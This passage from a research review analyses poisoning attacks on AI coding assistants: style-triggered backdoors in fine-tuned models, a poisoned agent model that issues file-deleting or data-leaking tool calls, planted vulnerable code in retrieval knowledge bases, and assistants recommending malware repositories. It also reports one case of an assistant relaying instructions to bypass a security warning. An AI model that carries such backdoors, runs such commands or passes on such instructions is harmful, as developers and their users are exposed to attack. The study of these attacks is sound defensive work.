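For CWE-20, the attack worked nearly every time on relevant code. Aghakhani and colleagues had left out this weakness because they lacked suitable real code, but Tran and colleagues used a language model to write the vulnerable programs they needed. These success rates are easier to interpret than attack@10 scores because the model produced only one completion per prompt.

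SQL injection was much harder to plant. The researchers suggest that Qwen's original safety training was the reason, though they didn't test this. The 1.0% rate on random scripts means little, since few randomly chosen programs would query a database. The cross-site scripting result is more suspicious, because the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in 83.2% of random scripts with the trigger, and many of those scripts presumably had nothing to do with web pages. The model may often have added code that didn't belong there, which a developer would probably notice.

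The main tests without the trigger used unformatted code, so they don't measure how often a developer who uses another formatter, such as Black, would receive the payload.

Even a small increase among other users matters if they greatly outnumber the targets. On relevant real scripts, the poison raises the rate of CWE-20 by 87.5 percentage points for Yapf users and by 2.4 points for everyone else. If 5% of the people who install the model use Yapf, about a third of the additional vulnerable suggestions would go to people outside the target group. The objective doesn't account for this because it gives both terms the same weight regardless of how many developers each one covers.

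The researchers used CodeQL, GitHub's widely used static analyser, to decide whether a completion was vulnerable. A developer who ran CodeQL on the finished program with the same rules would therefore have found every flaw that the table counts as a success. Tran and colleagues report that the attack also held up against a different scanner, CodeShield. Asking the model for secure code didn't lower the attack's success rate for CWE-20, which stayed at 94.9%.

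The attack seems to have required control over training. When the researchers mixed the poison with about 100,000 samples of ordinary formatted code and trained a smaller model on the mixture, the model behaved almost exactly like the original. The attack worked when they trained on the poison separately, but an attacker who can only plant files in someone else's corpus can't arrange that.

### Who would install it

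Tran and colleagues illustrate the attack with Alice, a developer building a website in Flask. She downloads the poisoned model because it is advertised as producing high-quality Python code, connects it to VS Code through the Continue plugin, and asks it to complete the code behind a registration form. Because she formats her code with Yapf, the model returns code with a flaw that lets an attacker crash the site.

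This attack depends on many conditions. Alice has to find the model among all the others on Hugging Face, trust an unknown publisher, use an editor plugin that accepts outside models, and have hardware that can run the model. She then has to use the right formatter, write the right kind of code, keep the suggestion, and deploy the program where an attacker can reach it. A developer whose assistant runs only its vendor's models would not encounter the poisoned one. The study does not estimate how many people would install such a model, and its high success rates apply only to those who do.

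The poisoned model's weaker performance is another obstacle for the attacker. According to the abstract, the model poisoned with CWE-20 dropped by less than 5% on two standard coding benchmarks, but the paper's table shows larger losses. The share of problems solved fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. The model poisoned with SQL injection solved only 73.8% of the HumanEval problems. Anyone who compared the attacker's model with the free original would have little reason to switch, although many people probably rely on the model's description instead.

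### A poisoned model that runs commands

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) looked for a way around that obstacle in *Kerkoporta*. Their attacker also publishes a poisoned open model, but intends it for coding agents. An agent's model can issue a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program, or harness, carries out, for example by running a command. Claude Code and Codex are both harnesses. The payload is a tool call that deletes the developer's files, leaks the commands she runs, or gives the attacker access to her computer.

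Unlike a code suggestion, this payload takes effect immediately, at least if the developer lets the agent work without asking for permission. Syros and colleagues leave out settings in which a person intervenes.

The attacker controls the training completely and knows how common harnesses present information to a model, which she can learn by running them. After publishing the model, she can't choose who installs it or which harness they use. The trigger is an unusual string that has to appear in something the agent reads, such as a file name. Someone has to put it there, which is a stronger assumption than the one in *Poison with Style*, where the developer's formatter supplies the trigger. In the tests, the researchers added the string to five open-source projects themselves. An attacker who can write to a file that the agent reads could also try prompt injection, without poisoning any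 model.

On these five projects, the attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of trials with a very large poison budget of one poisoned example for every two clean ones. With one for every four, average success ranged from 32.7% to 63.4%, depending on the model and payload.

Poisoning at first made the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, worse at ordinary tasks, lowering its score on one benchmark from 31.0% to 24.1%. After a short period of further training, it scored 35.6%, higher than before the attack, and the backdoor still worked. The clean model didn't get this extra training, so the comparison favors the poisoned one, but a developer choosing by benchmark score would still pick it. Scores on a second benchmark and for a model with 9 billion parameters didn't quite return to their original levels. The researchers didn't upload the poisoned models to any public site, so it is unknown whether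 real users would download them.

### Poisoned code that an assistant looks up

An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and poison the example code added to its prompt. Some assistants find this code with a program called a retriever, which compares the developer's request with a stored collection, the *knowledge base*, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The model then uses both the request and the examples to write its answer.

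*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows almost nothing about the target system. She can't see the knowledge base, retriever, model, prompt template or any defences, and she can't query the system while preparing the attack. This black-box setting is much stricter than those in the surrogate studies, where the attacker often had the victim's training data. She can only guess which tasks developers will ask about. For each task, she chooses a weakness that fits it, such as path traversal for a function that downloads a log file, and publishes one function that performs the task but contains that weakness.

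Let $p_i$ be the item she plants for task $i$, $E_i$ the set of examples that the retriever passes to the model, $y_i$ the model's answer and $w_i$ the chosen weakness. The attack on that task succeeds if

$$p_i\in E_i \quad\text{and}\quad y_i \text{ contains } w_i .$$

For the attack to work, the planted item has to reach the prompt and the model has to copy its flaw. The item serves as a bad example and, unlike a prompt injection, contains no instructions for the model.

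The researchers planted 85 functions in Java and C, covering ten weaknesses, in a knowledge base with 12,053 benign entries. The planted functions made up 0.7% of the total. For each of the 85 requests, the retriever passed three examples to the model, and the planted function was always among them.

The 0.7% ratio overstates how much poison the attack needs for any given request, because only one planted item is relevant, and it makes up about 0.008% of the knowledge base. Even that share has little effect on the outcome, because the retriever ranks entries by how closely they match the request. The planted function drops out of the top three only if three other entries match better, however many unrelated entries there are. A larger knowledge base therefore protects a developer only if it contains more good examples of the task at hand.

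| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks with CodeGuarder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama (13B) | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt, halved the attack's success rate on Qwen but helped less with the two models that specialise in code. It rarely kept the planted function out of the prompt, so the model usually received the bad example along with the advice.

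Some of these vulnerabilities would have appeared without the poison. When the researchers replaced each planted function with its secure counterpart, Code Llama still produced the chosen weakness in 25 of 85 answers. The poison therefore added 54 vulnerable answers, or about 64 percentage points. The increase varied a lot between weaknesses. Improper input validation in C rose from none of ten answers to all ten, while unsafe deserialisation rose only from three to five. Gadey and colleagues report this baseline only for Code Llama without CodeGuarder, so the defended rates may overstate the poison's effect.

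A language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether each answer contained the weakness. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same answers from Qwen, the success rate rose from 80% to 100% without the defence and from 40% to 61% with it. The measured rates are therefore rough, though the main results use the stricter judge. All three attacked models also ran on a single laptop, and larger commercial models may copy bad examples less often.

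The perfect retrieval rate is partly due to the set-up. Each test request described the function that the attacker had planted, and the planted functions came from the same collection of security fixes, ReposVul, as the benign entries. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, as the retriever still found all 85 items and 78 attacks on Code Llama succeeded. The attack was much less successful when the attacker had not anticipated the task. On 50 tasks from a separate benchmark covering the same kinds of weakness, a planted function reached the prompt only 8 times, and the answer contained a targeted weakness in 6 of those cases (12% of all tasks).

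### How the item gets into the knowledge base

In the experiment, the researchers put the planted functions into the knowledge base themselves. Their threat model assumes that the attacker publishes the code in a public repository or dataset and that the victim later copies it without inspecting every item. How hard it is to get planted code into a knowledge base this way depends on where the knowledge base comes from.

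If a company fills its assistant's retrieval database with code from its own projects, an attacker has to get a change past the company's reviewers. If the company downloads a published dataset instead, the attacker has to tamper with that dataset or release one that mixes poisoned code with good code, and hope the company adopts it. This is much like getting someone to install a poisoned model. An assistant that searches the web is the easiest target because nobody decides in advance which pages it may read, so the attacker only needs a page that the search finds.

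Criminals have already shown that malicious pages can reach users through assistants. According to Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026), a campaign known as FakeGit had about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub in July 2026, from about 6,600 accounts. The repositories imitate real projects and contain instructions to download and run a file, which installs malware that steals passwords and active login sessions. Island sells a security-focused browser to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it has published the list of repositories.

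More than 800 of the repositories posed as add-ons for AI agents. Some were "skills", which teach an agent a task, and others were MCP servers, which connect it to an outside service such as Gmail. These add-ons appeared more than 600 times in public directories, some of which reproduced the attackers' installation instructions. Another security company, Straiker AI, had reported fake MCP servers with the same malware earlier in the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories*.

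Island then asked three assistants for add-ons without giving them any links. When asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious repository as the first choice. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code found one genuine repository and one malicious one. It recommended the genuine one, but in one run it also passed on the malicious one's instructions, which included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

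Island doesn't report how many requests it tried or how often each assistant got it wrong, so these examples can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The requests were also for obscure free tools, where a fake may have little genuine competition. That fits the retrieval results, in which a planted item succeeds by being the closest match. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes a similar problem with ordinary search. Orchid, a developer, searched Bing for his own project by name and found a malicious copy.

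FakeGit supports the assumption that an outsider can put harmful material where assistants will find it. It provides much less evidence about whether assistants would copy a subtle weakness from such a page into a program, because the FakeGit payload is a program that the user has to download and run, and the instructions were convincing enough to work on people without an assistant's help.

### Speed, reversibility and evidence

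Retrieval attacks can take effect as soon as a search engine or knowledge base picks up the planted page. A data poisoner has to wait for the next crawl, then for training and release, and can't alter the payload afterwards. FakeGit's operators can change their payload at any time. IT-Administrator's *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware* reports a newer count by the security company Apiiro of at least 17,610 repositories in the campaign. Between 4 and 5 October 2026, the operators altered nearly 14,000 of them within 34 hours, mostly by changing the download link.

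Retrieved poison is also easier to undo, in principle. If the operator of a knowledge base deletes the planted function, the next request is safe and nobody has to retrain the model, though insecure code that developers have already accepted stays in their projects. On the open web, deletion is slower and less final. GitHub took about six weeks to remove two malicious repositories that Orchid had reported. According to IT-Administrator, when a malicious file is removed, the FakeGit operators point their links at another copy, so taking down individual files achieves little.

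A poisoned model download is moderately hard to undo. A developer who learns of the poisoning can go back to the original model in minutes. But Hugging Face can't recall copies that people have already installed, so a developer who never hears about the problem will keep using the poisoned model.

Retrieval attacks leave investigators much more evidence than training-data poisoning does. If the assistant keeps a record of what it retrieved, they can trace an insecure answer to a particular item and look up who published it. FakeGit left thousands of public repositories and malicious files that researchers could download and analyse, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed that planted training data put vulnerabilities into a production coding assistant. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of intent. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories,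 but a download does not necessarily mean an infection, and the count does not show how many downloads began with an assistant's recommendation.

Investigators of a poisoned model have its complete weights and can run as many tests as they like, but they may still miss a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Syros and colleagues point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. The scanner CodeScan might help, but its tests didn't include a model triggered by a code style.

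## Comparing the threat models

Six studies cover most of the ground between a planted file and a developer's finished program.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Access | Budget | Knowledge of the model | Source of the trigger | Defences tested | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schuster and colleagues | Make an insecure option more probable | Files in public repositories | At least 800 files per payload | A few coarse facts | The developer's own code | Two data filters, fine-pruning | Higher confidence, first place or top five |
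| Aghakhani and colleagues | Get software released with the payload | Files in the fine-tuning data | 160 of 80,000 files | Not the architecture | The developer's own code | Scan of the training data, fine-pruning | Payload in at least one of $k$ suggestions |
| Souly and colleagues | Install a hidden backdoor | Pre-training or fine-tuning data | 250 documents for gibberish | None used | A rare phrase that researchers add to the prompt | Further clean training | Changed behaviour after the trigger |
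| Oh and colleagues | Get insecure code into a developer's program | The model or its training data | Not varied | Complete, in the experiment | Ordinary terms in a request | The developer's judgement | Payload in the code handed in |
| Tran and colleagues | Give vulnerable code to users of one code style | Trains and publishes a model | About 6,800 to 16,400 poisoned examples | Complete | The developer's formatter | Safety prompts, further training, a code scanner | CodeQL finds the weakness in a single completion |
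| Gadey and colleagues | Put a chosen weakness into the answer to an expected task | Public code that a knowledge base copies | One function per task | None | A request for that task | Security advice in the prompt | Planted function retrieved, weakness in the answer |

An attacker who is weak in one column is usually strong in another. The attacker in CodePoisonRAG knows nothing about the system and plants only one function per task, but relies on someone to copy that function into the knowledge base. The attacker in *Poison with Style* has full control over her model but can't make anyone install it.

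The attackers' goals also differ, so what counts as a flaw in one attack can be intended in another. Tran and colleagues criticise the 2021 ECB attack for lacking stealth, because it takes effect whenever a developer uses an encryption library. An attacker who wants to reach as many developers as possible would want it to take effect that often.

### Five measures of success

Schuster and colleagues measure how probable the payload becomes and whether it is the top suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues check whether at least one of $k$ samples contains the payload, while CodePoisonRAG and *Poison with Style* test whether the model's output is vulnerable. Only Oh and colleagues examine the code that developers accepted.

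Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on the measure. When Schuster and colleagues poisoned Pythia's weights to make it recommend ECB everywhere, ECB appeared among the top five suggestions in 100% of the test files but came first in only 0.1%, with an average confidence of 0.4%.

The percentages also have different denominators, so ranking the attacks by them would be meaningless. TrojanPuzzle's 20.42% is a share of prompts. The 90% in the user study is a share of developers, each of whom could ask the tool several times. CodePoisonRAG's 93% is a share of requests that the researchers wrote to match a planted function.

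Whether code counts as vulnerable also depends on who or what judges it. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select vulnerable training examples and to score the results. They defend this as consistent, but it means the score partly reflects how well the model learned what CodeQL flags. In the user study by Oh and colleagues, one developer kept the risky option for running system commands but rejected website names that contained either of two special characters. The researchers counted his program as secure, although other characters can also separate commands in a shell. Counting it as vulnerable would have raised the generation tool's vulnerability rate for command injection from 70% to 80%.

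### From a planted file to an exploited program

For the attack to do harm, seven things have to happen. The poison enters the corpus, the backdoor survives training, a developer reaches the trigger, the assistant suggests the payload, the developer accepts it, the company ships the program, and the attacker is able to exploit it. The expected number of exploitable cases is

$$H = c\,s\,N\,g\,a\,r\,e .$$

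- $c$ is the probability that enough poison enters the corpus, and $s$ is the probability that the backdoor then survives training.
- $N$ is the number of times developers reach the trigger while using the poisoned assistant.
- $g$, $a$, $r$ and $e$ are the probabilities that the assistant suggests the payload, the developer accepts it, the company ships it and the attacker can exploit it. Each is conditional on the steps before it.

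The first two probabilities apply once to the whole attack, and the last four apply every time a developer reaches the trigger. An attacker with a small $c$ will usually get nothing, but may get many cases if her files get in.

The next table shows how each study handled each link. "Partly" means the researchers tested a limited version of the link, and "left out" means the study doesn't cover it.

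| Link | Schuster | Aghakhani | Souly | Oh | Tran | Gadey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison enters the corpus | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed, but assumes users install the model | Assumed, for the knowledge base |
| Backdoor survives training | Partly | Partly | Partly | Assumed | Partly | Not needed |
| Developer reaches the trigger | Partly | Partly | Assumed | Assumed | Partly | Partly |
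| Assistant suggests the payload | Measured | Measured | Measured, but not for insecure code | Not counted separately | Measured | Measured |
| Developer accepts it | Assumed | Assumed | Left out | Measured | Assumed | Left out |
| Company ships it | Left out | Assumed | Left out | Left out | Assumed | Left out |
| Attacker can exploit it | Assumed | Assumed | Left out | Assumed | Assumed | Left out |

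Nobody measured the last two links in the chain. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the impact depends largely on the security measures at each stage of development. They studied the developer as the last line of defence and assumed that a poisoned model had reached the editor.

The evidence on triggers comes from counts in existing code. In the part of the TrojanPuzzle data that the attacker used, roughly one file in 170 made the choice that the cross-site scripting attack targets, and one in 2,600 made the choice that the path traversal attack targets. (Both ratios rely on an estimate of the number of files in that part, based on its share of the data.) A targeted attack has far fewer opportunities. About 2,000 in every 100,000 repositories in the 2021 corpus had files that selected an AES mode. Schuster and colleagues estimated that the file header identifying basicRAT would match only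 about two such files per 100,000 repositories outside the project.

The links are not fully independent either. In basicRAT, the suggestions for the second encryption line depended heavily on the developer's choice in the first. A developer who accepts ECB once will probably see it suggested again in the same file.

### An illustrative estimate

No study followed a payload along the whole chain, but simple arithmetic can combine the results for two of the measured links. The combined figure is an illustration, not a finding of either study.

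If developers reach the trigger 1,000 times, TrojanPuzzle's average attack@10 of 20.42% means that the payload would appear among the ten suggestions about 204 times. In the user study, between 30% and 90% of developers accepted the payload, depending on the tool and the task. At those rates, developers would accept the payload in about 61 to 184 of the 204 cases.

These numbers almost certainly overstate the harm, because developers rarely see ten suggestions for one line. Under the simplifications used earlier for attack@k, a rate of 20.42% at $k=10$ is compatible with a rate of 2.3% for a single suggestion. That would mean 23 payloads in 1,000 prompts, of which developers would accept 7 to 21.

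The estimate also doesn't account for insecure code that would have been written without the attack. The original model already produced the insecure code within ten suggestions for 3.75% of prompts on average, or about 38 in 1,000. Subtracting those prompts before applying the acceptance rates reduces the estimate from 61 to 184 accepted payloads to about 50 to 150. Some of the remaining developers would have written the same flaw unaided, as nearly everyone did in the SQL task.

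The two percentages also come from different models. Aghakhani and colleagues measured 20.42% on a model with 350 million parameters, while the developers in Oh and colleagues' study used one with 6.1 billion. Oh and colleagues describe their tool as giving vulnerable code whenever a request contained the trigger. It must have done so far more often than one time in five, because nine out of ten developers handed in the payload.

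The 30% figure for the completion tool already includes developers who never saw the payload. Multiplying it by the chance of a suggestion therefore counts the missing suggestions twice, which lowers the result.

Finally, the estimate assumes that every attack gets enough files into the corpus. If only one in ten did, the average would fall from 61–184 to about 6–18, though each successful attack would still yield the full number. Code review would reduce the total further, as would the difficulty of exploiting whatever remained.

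### Which assumptions matter most

This ranking puts first the assumptions on which the most depends and for which the evidence is weakest.

1. **The backdoor survives later training.** If it doesn't, planting files achieves nothing. The evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors which all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds under clean training, depending on how the poison had been mixed in. Tran and colleagues trained a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure scripts. The attack's success rate hardly changed for input validation (97.6% before, 97.8% after) and fell from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection. Nobody appears to have planted insecure code in pre-training data and followed it through the full training of a commercial assistant.

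2. **Enough poison enters the right stage of training.** This is also all or nothing, but the support is better, since large collections do take in ordinary public repositories. Deduplication is the main known obstacle. Fine-tuning data may be harder to reach than the TrojanPuzzle threat model implies. Souly and colleagues say that the feasibility of poisoning it is less well studied, and they mention infiltrating outside contractors as one route. That takes a different kind of attacker from someone who uploads a repository.

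3. **The attacker can exploit the result.** None of the six studies tested this, and the answer depends on the payload. ECB mode is useless to her until she obtains the encrypted data, whereas SQL injection on a public website may require only its address. An attacker who poisons everyone's suggestions also has to find out which programs contain her payload.

4. **The payload is in the suggestion that the developer sees.** In the estimate above, this changes the result by a factor of nine. Attack@k results from small models can't settle it. Schuster and colleagues made ECB the top suggestion every time by poisoning GPT-2's training data, but that attack only had to reorder a list of short completions. For longer code, the strongest single-completion results from a poisoned model come from *Poison with Style*, where the attacker controlled the training.

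5. **Review and scanning miss the payload.** For the payloads in these studies, the evidence partly contradicts this assumption. Existing tools recognise several of them, and Copilot corrected most outdated protocol versions when researchers asked it to review code. A flaw that consists of a missing check has a better chance of getting through.

6. **Developers accept the payload.** This changes the estimate by a factor of three and has direct experimental support, though from small groups. Experience offered no clear protection. Oh and colleagues found no significant correlation between a developer's years of programming and the attack's success.

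7. **Developers supply the trigger themselves.** The attack depends on this completely, but it is a safe assumption when the trigger is a routine programming decision. An ordinary trigger need not be a weak one. When Tran and colleagues compared their formatter trigger with a fixed phrase, the poisoned models wrote SQL injection flaws for 67.2% and 27.5% of the generated test prompts respectively.

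8. **The attacker can manage without knowing the model.** In most tests this made little difference. The exception is the 2021 ECB attack, which worked on GPT-2 but not on Pythia.

### The case that the attack is realistic

An attacker doesn't need a high success rate. She prepares a few hundred files once and loses little if the attack fails. If developers using a popular assistant reach the trigger a million times, and one in 10,000 of those occasions ends in an exploitable program, she gets 100 exploitable programs.

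Some evidence also supports most of the links. Outsiders have placed large amounts of material in public training sources. A few hundred documents can install a simple backdoor, Hu and colleagues' malicious command survived further training, and professional developers submitted poisoned code.

Some experimental choices limited the attacker. Aghakhani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact mistake they had planted, and they made all their poisoned data from just ten source files.

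The main objection to this argument is that it takes the best result for each link from a different attack, when improving one link often weakens another. A common trigger gives the attacker more opportunities, but it also appears in more clean examples that contradict the poisoned ones. This may be why the TrojanPuzzle attacks did worst on cross-site scripting.

Getting developers to accept the payload involves a similar trade-off. They readily took the SQL payload, but they would have made the same mistake anyway. Scanners presumably check most thoroughly for easily exploited flaws. No single attack has yet performed well at every step, so the figure of one in 10,000 could be far too high, and no experiment provides a lower limit.

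### The case that laboratory settings exaggerate it

In the experiments, researchers poisoned the training data themselves, chose test prompts that led straight to the trigger, and did not have anyone review the resulting code. In the main studies of data poisoning, the code models were small by current standards and were not trained further before the main tests.

Unpoisoned assistants also produce so many flaws that a few planted ones may hardly matter. Oh and colleagues cite an early test by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, in which about 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote for high-risk situations were vulnerable. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62.07% of generated C programs were vulnerable. An attacker looking for vulnerable software can search for these accidental flaws instead of waiting months for a company to train on her files.

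Models with 13 billion parameters needed no more poisoned documents than much smaller ones to learn the gibberish backdoor. This weakens part of this objection, because it suggests that the size of current models does not in itself protect them.

Comparing planted flaws with accidental ones is harder. Planting a flaw gives the attacker one advantage, because she knows what to look for and can prepare an exploit before anyone else notices it. She gains little if the flaw is as common as SQL injection, because other attackers are already searching for it. She would gain much more from an unusual flaw that scanners don't recognise. But the payload that Aghakhani and colleagues found hardest to plant was also very rare in public code, so the flaws most worth planting may be the hardest to teach a model.
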